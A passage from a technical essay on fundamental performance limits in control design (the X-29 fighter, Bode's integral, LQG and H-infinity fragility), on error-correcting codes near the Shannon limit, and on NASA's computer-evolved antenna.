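| Mach 0.70, 20,000 ft | 2.86 | 1.25 | 1.8 | 32° | 45° |
| Mach 0.90, 8,000 ft | 5.12 | 1.50 | 2.7 | 21° | 35° |

At Mach 0.70 the peak was 1.8 and the aircraft still had its full 45 degrees. The gap between the peak and the limit also grew as the aircraft became more unstable. Part of that gap reflects performance that the limit doesn't account for.

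Grauer also found that Stein's bandwidth was correct, though for different reasons than Stein gave. The limit came from an actuator that began to lag at about 20 radians per second. Part of the control law compensated for this lag and extended the useful range to about 40. The fuselage did not start to bend until about 70 radians per second, and the computers sampled fast enough, so neither set the limit. Using the actuator's 20 as the bandwidth would have given a floor of about 3.0, which is far too pessimistic.

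So the available bandwidth depends partly on the controller, and the floor of 1.60 is an estimate based on engineering judgement. The integral itself is exact. Grauer computed it numerically for three versions of one loop and got 9.5872 each time, which is π times that model's unstable pole. When he applied Stein's method to the X-59, a newer NASA aircraft, a bandwidth guessed from the hardware made the aircraft look more robust than it was. He concluded that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits.

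The calculation would still have helped the X-29's designers by showing them that the difficulty lay in the aircraft. Several teams had used automated design methods that hid the problem, and by Stein's account they argued for years about what one team or another was doing wrong. The authorities eventually relaxed the requirement, and engineers measured the stability margins in flight. The integral helped explain why nobody could meet the original requirement, but confidence in the aircraft came from those measurements and from 374 test flights without an incident.

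### Searching every linear controller at once

Bode's integral sets a limit but does not produce a controller. Searching for one directly is hard because the sensitivity S = 1/(1 + GK) is nonlinear in the controller K, and the average of two controllers that each stabilise the plant G may not stabilise it.

A change of variable named after Dante Youla removes the difficulty. If the plant is stable, the controller can run a model of it, subtract the model's predicted output from the measured one, and pass the difference through a filter Q. Then S = 1 − GQ. Every stable Q gives a stable loop, and every stabilising linear controller corresponds to some stable Q. For an unstable plant the formula becomes S = M(X − NQ), where M, X and N are fixed functions computed from the plant.

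In both cases S is a straight-line function of Q, so averaging two choices of Q averages the two versions of S. If both versions stay below a limit at every frequency, their average does too. Engineers call a specification with this property convex, and computers can solve convex problems reliably, without getting stuck on a design that is better only than similar designs. Boyd and Barratt showed in *Linear Controller Design* (1991) that many practical specifications are convex.

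In practice, the designer builds Q as a weighted sum of fixed filters and has the computer find the weights. Boyd, Barratt and Norman (1990) explained, in a tutorial also called *Linear Controller Design*, that the designer can then determine whether any controller meets a given set of specifications, and so compute the limit of performance. If a search with 20 filters fails, a longer sum might still succeed, so the designer needs a bound that holds for all Q to rule out every linear controller. The designer can use convex optimisation to find such a bound by solving a companion problem, called the dual.

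For some plants the bound is simple enough to prove by hand. Consider

G = (s − 1)/((s − 2)(s + 1)).

This plant has an unstable pole at 2 and an unstable zero at 1. The zero makes the plant respond at first in the wrong direction. In the Youla formula, M is zero at 2 and N is zero at 1, so S must be 0 at s = 2 and 1 at s = 1 whatever Q the designer chooses.

Dividing S by (s − 2)/(s + 2) cancels the zero of S at 2 and leaves the peak unchanged, because the fraction has size 1 at every real frequency. At s = 1, S is 1 and the fraction is −1/3, so the quotient is −3. A stable function is never larger in the right half-plane than its peak over the real frequencies, so the peak of S is at least 3 for every linear controller. Unlike the X-29 figure, this limit requires no assumption about bandwidth.

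The method tends to produce controllers that are hard to read. A later paper, *Closed-Loop Convex Analysis of Performance Limits for Linear Control Systems* (Boyd and Barratt, 1992), acknowledged that the control laws have high degree and that the solution rarely has an explicit formula, though a digital signal processor can run it. A limit on the controller's complexity is not convex, because averaging two simple choices of Q generally gives a more complicated one. The method can therefore establish whether a controller exists, but not, in general, whether a simple one does. An engineer who followed Rudin's advice to look for a readable design would generally have to search without knowing whether one exists.

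### Optimal controllers with no margin for error

Long before these methods, engineers could compute optimal controllers using linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, which they studied heavily in the 1960s. LQG control minimises the average of a measure that combines deviations from the target with the effort used to correct them. The controller estimates the state of the plant from noisy measurements and multiplies the estimate by fixed gains.

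Theorists had proved that a simpler version of the LQG controller, which measures every state directly, always tolerates 60 degrees of extra lag, as well as large errors in gain. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the full LQG controller has no guaranteed tolerance for either.

Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two states, one input and one measurement. The weight q sets the penalty on deviations, and the weight σ sets the strength of the random disturbances. The controller is exactly optimal for the modelled plant, but the loop becomes unstable if the plant's actual gain exceeds the modelled gain by more than a fraction 1/(fd), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). With both weights at 1, a gain 6% too high or 8% too low makes the loop unstable. With both at 10,000, a gain 0.01% too high does.

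Even the guarantee for the simpler version assumes that the controller acts continuously, whereas a digital computer acts in steps. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) points out that in discrete time there is no guaranteed margin, even when the controller measures every state.

H-infinity control, which theorists developed in the 1980s, addresses the weakness that Doyle exposed. It limits the largest amplification from disturbances to errors at any frequency, rather than an average cost. The designer chooses weighting functions that set how much each frequency matters, and can treat inaccuracies in the model as disturbances.

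In 1989, John Doyle and three colleagues gave the standard solution in *State-space solutions to standard H2 and H∞ control problems*. To check whether a controller can keep the worst amplification below a target γ, the computer solves two Riccati equations, which are quadratic equations whose unknowns are matrices. Roughly, one is for controlling the plant with full information, and the other is for estimating its state from the measurements. Such a controller exists if and only if both equations have suitable positive solutions and the largest eigenvalue of their product is below γ².

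If the test succeeds, the same formulas give the controller. If it fails, that proves no linear controller can meet the target. The designer lowers γ after each success and raises it after each failure, closing in on the best achievable value from both sides, much as the Parks–McClellan algorithm brackets the best filter.

The resulting controller has as many internal states as the plant, which Doyle and his co-authors define to include the weighting functions. Detailed weighting functions therefore produce a large controller. One published controller for a magnetic suspension system, designed with a refinement of the H-infinity method, is seventh-order, while the plant is third-order. Its 14 coefficients range from about 1,500 to almost 10¹⁸, and none of them has a separate function.

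These controllers are also holistic designs. In *Fragility problem revisited* (2007), Moreira and Basilio changed one number in a weighting function from 0.1 to 0.2, and all seven free coefficients of the optimal controller changed. The designs are only partly opaque, though. An H-infinity controller is structured similarly to an LQG controller, with an estimator followed by gains, and Moreira and Basilio could explain the effect of their change. In problems of this type, the number they changed always reappears as one of the rates at which the finished loop settles.

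### The dispute over fragile controllers

H-infinity control can protect a loop against errors in the plant model without protecting it against errors in the controller. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, gave examples of optimal and robust controllers that would no longer stabilise the loop if their coefficients changed by a vanishingly small amount. They observed that such controllers usually have extremely poor gain and phase margins, so a small change in the plant could be just as dangerous.

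Their first example used the plant G above, with its pole at 2 and its zero at 1. They sought the controller that could tolerate the largest increase in gain. The optimal controller could withstand an increase by a factor of 3.5, but it became unstable if the gain fell by 0.08%.

The control theorist Pertti Mäkilä objected in a published exchange, *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998). He argued that the problem was already well known and came from badly chosen examples, and that a designer could easily fix it by changing either the optimisation criterion or the way the controller is implemented. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed on every count. In *Fragility and robustness puzzles* (1999), Mäkilä found that their first controller contained a calculation error. The corrected controller was little better, since a 0.35% fall in the gain still destabilised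 it.

Moreira and Basilio traced the problem to the objective. Maximising the tolerance for increases in gain uses up the tolerance for decreases, which the objective did not include. When they instead minimised the peak of S for the same plant, they got a first-order controller that stays stable for gains between 0.75 and 1.50 times the nominal value. Its coefficients can all be wrong by up to 14%. The gain range is almost exactly what a peak of 3 guarantees, and the proof above shows that no linear controller can have a lower peak for this plant.

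Moreira and Basilio also showed that Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure of fragility could be badly misleading. The measure is the size of the smallest combined change in the coefficients that destabilises the loop, divided by the size of the whole list of coefficients. For the magnetic suspension controller, the smallest such change altered one coefficient, with a value of about 1,500, by 80%. Dividing that change by a total near 10¹⁸ gave a tolerance of about 10⁻¹³ percent. When they allowed every coefficient to vary by the same percentage, the loop tolerated errors of 6.6%.

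Their results refute the general criticism of H-infinity methods, but Keel and Bhattacharyya's warning still holds. Single-precision arithmetic stores a coefficient to within about 0.000006%, so rounding the coefficients would not have destabilised even the worst example. But a gain 0.35% lower than expected is ordinary for a plant. An optimiser given a carelessly chosen objective can return a dangerous controller that is optimal by every criterion the designer specified, like the optimal filter with a ninefold peak in its transition band.

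### Actuators that reach their limits

All the theorems so far assume a linear loop, in which a command ten times as large produces a response ten times as large. Real actuators no longer respond this way once they reach their limits. In the simple plant at the start of this section, the deviation grows at a rate equal to itself. If the motor can push with a strength of at most 1 and a gust of wind carries the deviation past 1, the plant moves away faster than the motor can push it back. No controller can then recover, even though the same loop is stable for small deviations.

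Limits on speed cause a subtler problem. If a control surface can move at no more than 60 degrees per second, it can follow a command that swings 2 degrees either way at frequencies up to 30 radians per second, but one that swings 20 degrees either way only up to 3 radians per second. In effect, large commands reduce the available bandwidth, and with an unstable aircraft the peak of S then rises steeply. In Stein's simulation of an X-29 controller, the response to small commands matched the linear theory. As the commands grew, the surface reached its maximum speed, and a slightly larger command sent the aircraft out of control.

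The JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed twice for this reason. On 2 February 1989, a prototype crashed while landing on one of its first test flights, though the pilot survived. Investigators attributed the crash to unstable oscillations in which the actuators had reached their limits. The aircraft had three digital control channels and three analogue backups to protect against component failures, but press reports suggested that no component had failed.

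Engineers redesigned and retested the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed from similar causes in August 1993. Another redesign succeeded, and the manufacturer completed a batch of 30 aircraft in 1996. Similar oscillations had nearly destroyed a prototype of the American F-22 in 1992. These events don't contradict Bode's integral or the stability theory of linear loops, because the designers had relied on that theory in conditions where its assumptions did not hold.

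Stein gave a similar explanation of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, though he called it very simplified. At low power, more steam in the reactor strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. Written rules prohibited sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat, but no hardware enforced them. The operators ran the reactor at 200 megawatts and disabled automatic shutdown circuits. When the power began to climb, the control system drove the available control rods in at full speed, but they moved too slowly. Stein estimated the unstable pole at between 1.5 and 2 radians per second, about the same as that of a ten-foot stick balanced on the hand. Anyone can balance such a stick if their hand can move fast and far enough.

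### Controllers learned from data

Bode's integral applies to a linear controller however it was designed, including by learning from data. A neural-network controller is nonlinear, so the integral does not apply to it directly. But most such controllers behave almost linearly for small deviations from steady operation, and the integral applies to that linear approximation. Claims about larger deviations require other methods, such as the proofs engineers have attempted for aircraft collision avoidance.

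Learning also adds a cost of its own, because the learner has to discover the plant from experiments. Lee and colleagues proved a lower bound on that cost for LQG problems. It concerns the excess cost, meaning how much worse the learned controller performs than the best controller for the true plant. With one unknown parameter and N experiments,

excess cost ≥ H/(4NF), once N is large enough.

F is the information each experiment gives about the parameter. H measures how sharply the cost rises when the controller's design uses a slightly wrong value. The reasoning is roughly that no method can estimate the parameter with an average squared error much below 1/(NF), and an error of size e raises the cost by about ½He². The bound applies to the worst case among plants close to the true one, so an algorithm can't beat it by ignoring the data and happening to guess correctly.

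A simple method comes within a factor of two of this limit when there is plenty of data. It fits a model to the data and then designs the controller as if the model were exact. More elaborate algorithms can therefore improve on it only a little, unless someone also improves the experiments or the plant.

Lee and colleagues applied the bound to a plant modelled on Doyle's counterexample, using a single number σ for both the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort. As they reduced σ, the best achievable cost settled to a constant, but the excess cost from learning grew in proportion to 1/(Nσ^(3/2)). If σ falls by a factor of 100, the learner needs about 1,000 times as much data to do equally well. A more accurate sensor makes the problem harder to learn, because the optimal controller becomes more aggressive and relies more on exact knowledge of the plant. A designer can make the controller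 less fragile by assuming more noise than there is, at some loss of performance.

The theorem covers learned controllers that are linear and stay fixed after training, so it does not strictly apply to neural networks, but some experimental evidence points the same way. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study that applied reinforcement learning to balancing a pole on a cart, with only partial measurements of its motion. Reinforcement learning needed many more samples on the versions of the task that control theory predicts to be fragile.

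The theorem also assumes that the true plant belongs to the family of models that the learner considers. Lee and colleagues analysed a variant that breaks this assumption, in which the learner assumes a value for one part of the actuator's effect that is wrong by ε. The learner still estimates the remaining parameter correctly, but it incurs an excess cost of about ε²H, which more data does not reduce. H is enormous when σ is small, so a tiny modelling error can ruin the controller.

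Adaptive controllers, which keep learning while they operate, fall outside this theorem but have a difficulty of their own. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (2026) concerns nonlinear systems whose output tends to grow as some power of its present value, where the controller knows neither the power nor its coefficient. One of its results is that a single controller can keep the output bounded forever if the power belongs to a known finite list of values below 4 and the coefficient and disturbances stay within known bounds. The proof relies on the fact that different powers predict clearly different outputs only when the output is large. This result guarantees only that some finite bound exists, and for an aircraft that bound could be far beyond what the wings can withstand.

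## Error-correcting codes near the Shannon limit

The X-29's controller fell well short of the theoretical limit on its performance. Designers of error-correcting codes have come within about 1% of their own limit, the Shannon limit, measured in signal power, using codes chosen largely at random.

An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to a message so that a receiver can recover the message after noise corrupts part of it. The channel is whatever carries the bits, such as a radio link or a disk. In the simplest environment model, the binary symmetric channel, each bit flips with the same probability, independently of the others.

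If a channel flips 11% of its bits, and the sender transmits each bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, about 3.4% of the bits still come out wrong. Getting below 0.1% requires sending each bit 11 times. The code's rate, the number of message bits per transmitted bit, is then only 1/11, and it would have to keep falling towards zero to make errors ever rarer.

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved that better codes avoid this. Every such channel has a capacity C. At any rate below C, some code makes the error probability as small as the designer likes, provided the blocks of bits are long enough. At any rate above C, no code does. If the channel flips bits with probability p,

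C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.11, C is almost exactly 0.5, so one redundant bit for each message bit is just about enough.

### Why almost every code is good

Shannon proved the achievability half without constructing a code. Suppose the sender uses blocks of n bits and picks 2^(Rn) codewords by tossing coins, where R is the rate. The channel flips about 0.11n bits of each block, which can happen in roughly 2^(0.5n) ways. The receiver therefore has about 2^(0.5n) candidates for the transmitted block and looks for a codeword among them.

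The right codeword is almost certainly among the 2^(0.5n) candidate strings. Each wrong codeword has random bits, so it is among them with probability 2^(0.5n)/2^n, or 2^(−0.5n). With 2^(Rn) codewords, the chance that at least one wrong codeword is among them is at most about 2^(−(0.5−R)n), which shrinks rapidly as n grows if R is below 0.5. The other risk, that the noise flips far more bits than usual, also shrinks as blocks get longer.

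This error probability is an average over all possible codes, so at least one code does as well as the average. Nearly all of them are good, because at most a tenth can have more than ten times the average error probability.

The other half, the converse, is an impossibility theorem, and a similar count shows why it holds. Each codeword can turn into about 2^(0.5n) different received blocks. Only 2^n blocks exist, so there is room for about 2^(0.5n) codewords before these sets overlap heavily. Shannon showed that some uncertainty about the message must remain at rates above capacity. Later theorists proved that, at these rates, the chance of decoding a block correctly falls towards zero as blocks get longer. The converse covers every code and every decoder for this channel, including any that a computer might learn.

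### The cost of finite blocks

Capacity is a limit for blocks of unlimited length. Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2010), in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*, worked out how much of it a designer must give up at a particular length n and block error probability ε:

best rate ≈ C − √(V/n) Q⁻¹(ε).

V measures how much the noise varies from block to block, and is about 0.89 for the channel with 11% flips. Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability ε, which is 3.09 for an error probability of 0.001. At length 1,000, the best rate is therefore about 0.50 − √(0.89/1,000) × 3.09, or 0.41. Each block can carry about 410 message bits at that reliability, rather than 500. Reaching 90% of capacity takes blocks of about 3,200 bits.

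The formula is an approximation. According to the survey *Finite-Blocklength Information Theory* (2025), computing the exact best rate is intractable even for this channel, so theorists bound it from above and below. For a channel that flips 11% of bits, Polyanskiy and colleagues found upper and lower bounds on the message length that differ by only three or four bits. The lower bound comes from random codes, so random codes are close to optimal at practical lengths too.

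Comparing a code with the finite-length limit instead of capacity can change how good it looks. Polyanskiy and colleagues found that the longer codes in one family came closer to capacity, but that the relative gap to the best rate possible at each length was about the same. They estimated that about half of the distance between the best codes of the time and capacity was unavoidable at finite length. *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) recommends that designers use the error rate predicted by the finite-length approximation as their target.

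### Structure that makes decoding possible

Although random codes are nearly optimal, nobody can use a long one directly. A code with 410 message bits has about 10¹²³ codewords, and the receiver would have to find the one closest to what arrived. Storing the code is easier, because the designer can draw 410 codewords at random and form the rest by adding them together, with almost no loss of performance. But nobody knows an efficient way to find the closest codeword in an arbitrary code of this kind, and some ciphers depend on that difficulty.

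Designers therefore had to give up some randomness. They added structure so that a computer could decode the result, whether or not a person could understand it.

Robert Gallager had published one such structure in 1962, the low-density parity-check (LDPC) code. A parity check requires a certain group of bits to contain an even number of 1s. In a typical LDPC code, each bit belongs to three checks and each check covers six bits, which gives a rate of one half. The designer connects bits to checks at random within those constraints, and nobody can say what any single connection contributes.

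The receiver decodes with an algorithm called belief propagation. On the channel with 11% flips, the first round works like this.

1. Each bit starts with odds of about 8 to 1 that it arrived correctly.
2. For each bit in a check, the decoder finds the value that would satisfy the check, given the other five bits as received. This value is right if an even number of those five flipped, which has a probability of 64%, or odds of 1.8 to 1.
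3. The decoder multiplies the odds together. If all three checks support the received value, its odds rise to 48 to 1. If all three contradict it, they fall to 1.4 to 1.

The decoder then repeats the second and third steps with the new odds. When it passes a bit's odds back to a check, it leaves out the evidence that came from that check, to avoid counting it twice. With this pattern of connections, 11% flipped bits is slightly too many, and the decoder stalls. Long codes of this kind can correct about 8%.

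Turbo codes, which Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented in 1993, made this style of decoding famous. The sender encodes the message twice with simple encoders, shuffling the bits before the second encoding. The receiver has a decoder for each version, and the two decoders exchange odds in rounds. According to a chapter of MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, the invention "ignited great excitement" and became the first capacity-approaching code in wide practical use. Turbo codes achieved fairly low error rates within 1 to 2 decibels (dB) of the Shannon limit, which means they needed 26% to 58% more signal power than the theoretical minimum.

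Interest in Gallager's codes then revived. *Near Shannon Limit Performance of Low Density Parity Check Codes* (MacKay and Neal, 1996) reported experiments in which these codes came almost as close to the limit as turbo codes. Both kinds of code are based on what *Efficient Encoding of Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (Richardson and Urbanke, 2001) calls "constrained random code ensembles and iterative decoding algorithms".

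### Predicting whether the decoder will succeed

Experiments could show that a code worked, but not how much noise similar codes would tolerate. Density evolution is a method for calculating that tolerance. It is simplest for a channel that erases each bit with probability ε and delivers the rest correctly. A code of rate one half cannot work on this channel if ε exceeds 0.5.

Take the LDPC code above, and let x be the fraction of connections along which a bit's value is still missing. A check can supply a missing bit only if it has the other five, which happens with probability (1 − x)⁵. A bit stays missing along one connection if the channel erased it and neither of its other two checks can supply it. After the next round, the fraction is therefore

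ε(1 − (1 − x)⁵)².

If ε is 0.40, x falls from 0.40 to 0.34, then 0.31, then 0.28, and after 16 rounds it is below 0.001. If ε is 0.45, x stops falling at about 0.36. The dividing value of ε, which engineers call the threshold, is about 0.43.

On channels that flip bits or distort signals, the decoder's odds can take many values, so density evolution tracks their whole distribution. Richardson and Urbanke (2001) gave a general method for such channels in *The Capacity of Low-Density Parity-Check Codes Under Message-Passing Decoding*. They proved that when the noise is below the threshold, a code drawn at random from the family reaches any target error probability, with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast as the code gets longer. One calculation therefore shows that almost every sufficiently long code in the family works, without anyone having to examine the particular code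 drawn.

Designers could now search for families with better thresholds. In *Design of Capacity-Approaching Irregular Low-Density Parity-Check Codes*, Richardson, Shokrollahi and Urbanke (2001) let some bits and checks have many more connections than others, and chose the pattern carefully. *On the design of low-density parity-check codes* (Chung, Forney and colleagues, 2001) reported a family with a threshold 0.0045 dB from the Shannon limit for Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each transmitted pulse. That gap corresponds to about 0.1% more signal power than the minimum.

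That figure is a calculation for codes of unlimited length. Chung and colleagues simulated a somewhat simpler code with blocks of ten million bits. At an error rate of one bit in a million, it came within 0.04 dB of the limit, which means it needed about 0.9% more power than the theoretical minimum. At a million bits per second, one block takes ten seconds to fill, far too long for a phone call.

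### Error floors

A simulation that stops at one error in a million can also miss a serious fault. As the signal gets stronger, the error rate of an LDPC code first drops steeply, but in many codes it then levels off in a region engineers call the error floor. Density evolution does not predict the floor, because it assumes that the evidence reaching a bit never loops back to it. Real codes have finite length and always contain loops, and the floor depends on small groups of bits in the particular code.

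According to *Error Floor Approximation for LDPC Codes in the AWGN Channel* (Butler and Siegel, 2012), David MacKay and Michael Postol traced the residual errors of a 2,640-bit Margulis code to certain small sets of bits. Tom Richardson analysed such sets in an influential 2003 paper and named them trapping sets.

One kind of set in this code has 14 bits, each belonging to three checks, which makes 42 connections. If all 14 bits are wrong, only four of the code's 1,320 checks fail, and each of those has one connection to the set. The other 38 connections lead in pairs to 19 checks. Each of these contains two wrong bits, so it still has an even number of 1s and passes. The decoder treats those 19 checks as evidence for the wrong values and may never correct them.

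As with digital filters, part of the fault lay in the arithmetic, which the theory did not cover. Many decoders cap the odds so that the numbers fit in memory, and the cap can prevent correct evidence from outside a trapping set from outweighing the errors inside it. In the original experiment, the floor of the Margulis code began at about one failed block in a million. Butler and Siegel removed the cap and saw no floor even at one failure in 55 million. Their simulation at that level ran for 8,600 hours and produced 154 failures, only one of which was a 14-bit trapping set.

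Ordinary simulation cannot show whether a code has an error floor at even lower failure rates. Butler and Siegel estimate that simulation can measure rates down to about one failure in 100 million blocks in software and one in ten billion on special hardware. Their own simulation ran about a million blocks an hour. At that speed, it would take about 340 years to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a trillion, by the same rule of three that limits tests of flight software.

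Richardson avoided the wait by simulating only the noise that affects known trapping sets and combining the results. His predictions were accurate and reached error rates orders of magnitude lower than ordinary simulation could. The method depends on knowing the trapping sets, and finding them all is difficult. *Exhausting Error-Prone Patterns in LDPC Codes* (Wang, Kulkarni and Poor, 2006) proved that this problem is NP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. The paper's algorithms could find every trapping set of up to 11 bits in codes about 500 bits long. *A Sub-Graph Expansion-Contraction Method for Error Floor Computation* (Raveendran, Declercq and Vasić, 2020) presents a later method that starts from the short loops in a code and tries every error pattern in the region around each one.

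This is a limited kind of mechanistic understanding. Engineers needed to know only which small groups of connections could make the decoder fail, not what each connection contributed. Some then designed codes with fewer such groups. Others changed the decoder, as Zhang and Siegel did in *Quantized Iterative Message Passing Decoders with Low Error Floor for LDPC Codes* (2012).

DVB-S2, a standard for satellite television, adds a second code around the LDPC code. This is an algebraic code proven to correct any pattern of errors up to a certain size. Trapping sets are usually small, so a little extra redundancy is enough to correct the errors they leave.

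Communication systems can also tolerate a code that sometimes fails, as long as the receiver can detect the failures. A decoder stuck in the 14-bit trapping set still has four failed checks, so the receiver can request the block again. Polyanskiy and colleagues calculated that, for 1,000 message bits on a channel with a capacity of one half, throughput with retransmission is highest at an error rate of 1.67%, or about one failed block in 60.

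### Polar codes

Polar codes, which Erdal Arıkan introduced in 2009, have a structure that makes their performance provable. Suppose a channel erases half its bits at random. The sender has two bits, a and b, and transmits b and a + b, which is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1. The receiver first works out a, which requires both transmitted bits and so fails with probability 0.75. Once it has a, it can find b from either transmitted bit, so that step fails with probability 0.25.

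The two uses of the channel now behave like one worse channel and one better one. Applying the same step again gives four positions with failure probabilities of about 0.94, 0.56, 0.44 and 0.06. As the step is repeated, almost every position becomes either nearly perfect or nearly useless, and the share of nearly perfect ones approaches the channel's capacity. The sender puts message bits in the good positions and fixed zeros in the rest.

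A block of a polar code can fail only if one of its message positions fails. The block's error probability is therefore at most the sum of the error probabilities of those positions, and for the erasure channel the designer can calculate this sum exactly. This gives a guarantee for a particular code, which density evolution does not, even at error rates far too low to simulate. The designer also knows how reliable each position is and why it is used. But the guarantee depends on the channel model, and it applies to a simple decoder that decides one bit at a time. Engineers usually prefer a decoder that keeps a list of candidate messages and uses a few extra check bits to choose between them, and they use simulation to measure how much this helps.

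### Codes and decoders found by learning

Anyone can check the smallest learned codes in full. *Learning Binary Autoencoder-Based Codes with Progressive Training* (2025) describes a neural network that learned to encode four message bits in seven and to decode them after random bit flips. Its code is equivalent to one that Richard Hamming found in the 1940s. Each of the 128 possible received blocks is at most one flip away from exactly one of the 16 codewords, so the code has as many codewords as a seven-bit code can have if it corrects any one flip.

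For larger codes, researchers have had more success using AI to search and an exact algorithm to check. They usually search for codes with a large minimum distance, the smallest number of bits in which any two codewords differ. *Evolving Towards Better Codes* (Seddas, Shashkov and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write search programs, drawing on a library of 87 hand-written functions. The programs found seven codes with larger minimum distances than any previously known codes of the same length and message size. One encodes 21-bit messages as 200-bit codewords that differ in at least 77 places, so it can correct any 38 flipped bits. The researchers verified each code by enumerating its codewords, about two million in this example. *Machine learning discovers new champion codes* (2025) used a neural network to predict minimum distances and guide the search, which cut the number of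 exact calculations by up to half compared with random search.

AI-guided search has also produced impossibility results. *Researcher-in-the-Loop Evolutionary Discovery of Entanglement-Assisted Quantum Code Families* (2026) includes a new family of quantum codes, with a certificate checked in Lean, and certified proofs that codes with certain other parameters do not exist.

A certified minimum distance is a worst-case guarantee and doesn't determine how often a code fails in use. Liu and Marquardt (2026), in *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution*, ran their search with two objectives. One was a formula that rewards distance, and the other was the error rate in a simulation of the whole quantum circuit. The second typically led to codes with lower error rates, often despite smaller distances.

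*Learning Joint Synchronization, Channel Estimation, and Decoding* (Chen, Durisi and Häger, 2026) compares a learned code with a finite-length bound. The learned system sends 64 bits in a packet of 64 symbols, over a radio channel that delays the signal by an unknown amount and changes its strength four times per packet. The conventional 5G schemes tested use eight of the symbols for known signals, called pilots, that let the receiver estimate the delay and strength. The learned system has no pilots. The table gives the extra signal power, relative to the bound, that each scheme needs to deliver all but one packet in a thousand without error.

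| Scheme | Extra power needed |
|---|---|
| 5G polar code with list decoding | 2.1 dB |
| Learned code with three added check bits | about 2.9 dB |
| 5G LDPC code | 3.1 dB |
| Learned code alone | 4.5 dB |

The bound is an achievability theorem for codes with pilots, so every scheme in the table has room to improve. The gap to the best possible code may be larger than the gap to this bound.

The learned code did come first on bit error rate, needing 1.7 dB less power than the polar code to reach one wrong bit in a thousand. Chen and colleagues had trained it to get individual bits right, but a single wrong bit ruins a packet. The same mismatch affects learned variants of polar codes, and according to *DeepPolar+* (2025) it has hindered their practical adoption.

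Other researchers keep a conventional code and learn only the decoder. In *Code Rate Optimization via Neural Polar Decoders*, Aharoni, Huleihel and colleagues (2025) did this for channels that nobody has modelled. Their networks learn from samples of a channel's inputs and outputs, and estimate how much information the channel carries. The researchers then build a polar code from those estimates, so the code's reliability depends on how accurate the estimates are.

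Learned decoders can be very sensitive to departures from the noise they trained on. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (Lei, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) tested two that outperform belief propagation on ordinary Gaussian noise, but did not compare them with the finite-length bounds. On a 49-bit LDPC code with a strong signal, the better decoder failed on about one block in 50,000. Adding random disturbances a thousandth of the size of the received signal raised the failure rate to one in 9,800. A single disturbance of the same size, designed to cause failures and added to every block, raised it to about one in 640, and disturbances tailored to each block raised it to one in 26. Disturbances designed against one learned decoder often worked on the other as well, but did much less harm to belief propagation.

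## Antennas, optical devices and circuits found by computer search

Maxwell's equations predict how a piece of metal of any shape will radiate radio waves, so a computer can search for antennas by calculating how well thousands of candidate shapes would work. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex searched for an electronic circuit by loading each candidate onto a real chip and measuring what it did, without using any equations. Both kinds of search found designs that no engineer would have drawn. NASA put one of the antennas into orbit, but Thompson's circuit began to make errors when he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

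### NASA's evolved antenna

In March 2006, NASA's Space Technology 5 mission launched three satellites, each about half a metre across. Each had one antenna on top and one underneath. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, described the original specification:

- The antenna had to transmit at 8,470 megahertz and receive at about 7,209 megahertz, using circularly polarised waves.
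- In every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical, its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions.
- It could reflect no more than about 0.8% of the power at the transmitting frequency and 4% at the receiving frequency. (The specification stated these as voltage ratios of 1.2 and 1.5.)
- It had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and 15 across.

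The team used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best-scoring candidates in a population to produce new ones. Each candidate was a short program for building one arm of an antenna. A "forward" command added a straight piece of wire with a given length and thickness, and three "rotate" commands changed the direction of the next piece. The program could also branch. The computer ran the program to build an arm from a stub of wire 0.4 centimetres long, then added three copies, each turned a further 90 degrees.

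The computer scored each candidate by multiplying three penalties: one for reflected power, one for weak signals in directions spaced five degrees apart, and one for the number of directions in which the signal fell below the minimum. The team set the target signal strength half a decibel above the requirement in case the simulation overestimated it. They also simulated each antenna several times with small random changes to its joints and wire thickness, and counted only the worst score, because nobody could bend the wire exactly as the program specified.

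The team simulated the antennas with the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, a standard program for wire antennas. Simulating a satellite 13 to 15 wavelengths wide thousands of times would have taken too long, so during the search they replaced its top surface with an infinite metal sheet. They then simulated the best designs again on a sheet of the correct size and shape.

Lohn and colleagues described the winning antenna as "organic-looking" and thought expert designers would probably not have produced it. The program that builds it is no easier to understand than the antenna, and contains runs of up to a dozen rotations where two would have been enough.

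The team built the antenna and tested it at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in a chamber whose walls absorb radio waves. They reported that it met every performance requirement, although the measured reflections were slightly above the limits. They attributed the excess to a mismatch in the test equipment, so in 2003 the evidence that the antenna met the reflection limits was still partly their prediction that it would do so once the mismatch was corrected.

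A contractor had meanwhile designed a conventional antenna with four wires wound into a helix. Linden, Hornby and colleagues compared the two designs in 2006 on a mock-up of the satellite. A pair of helical antennas had an efficiency of 38%, one of each design 80%, and a pair of evolved antennas 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix. The comparison was not quite even, because the contractor had aimed for a different radiation pattern, with a strong signal close to the horizontal. The mission's managers accepted that pattern even though it did not strictly meet the written requirement.

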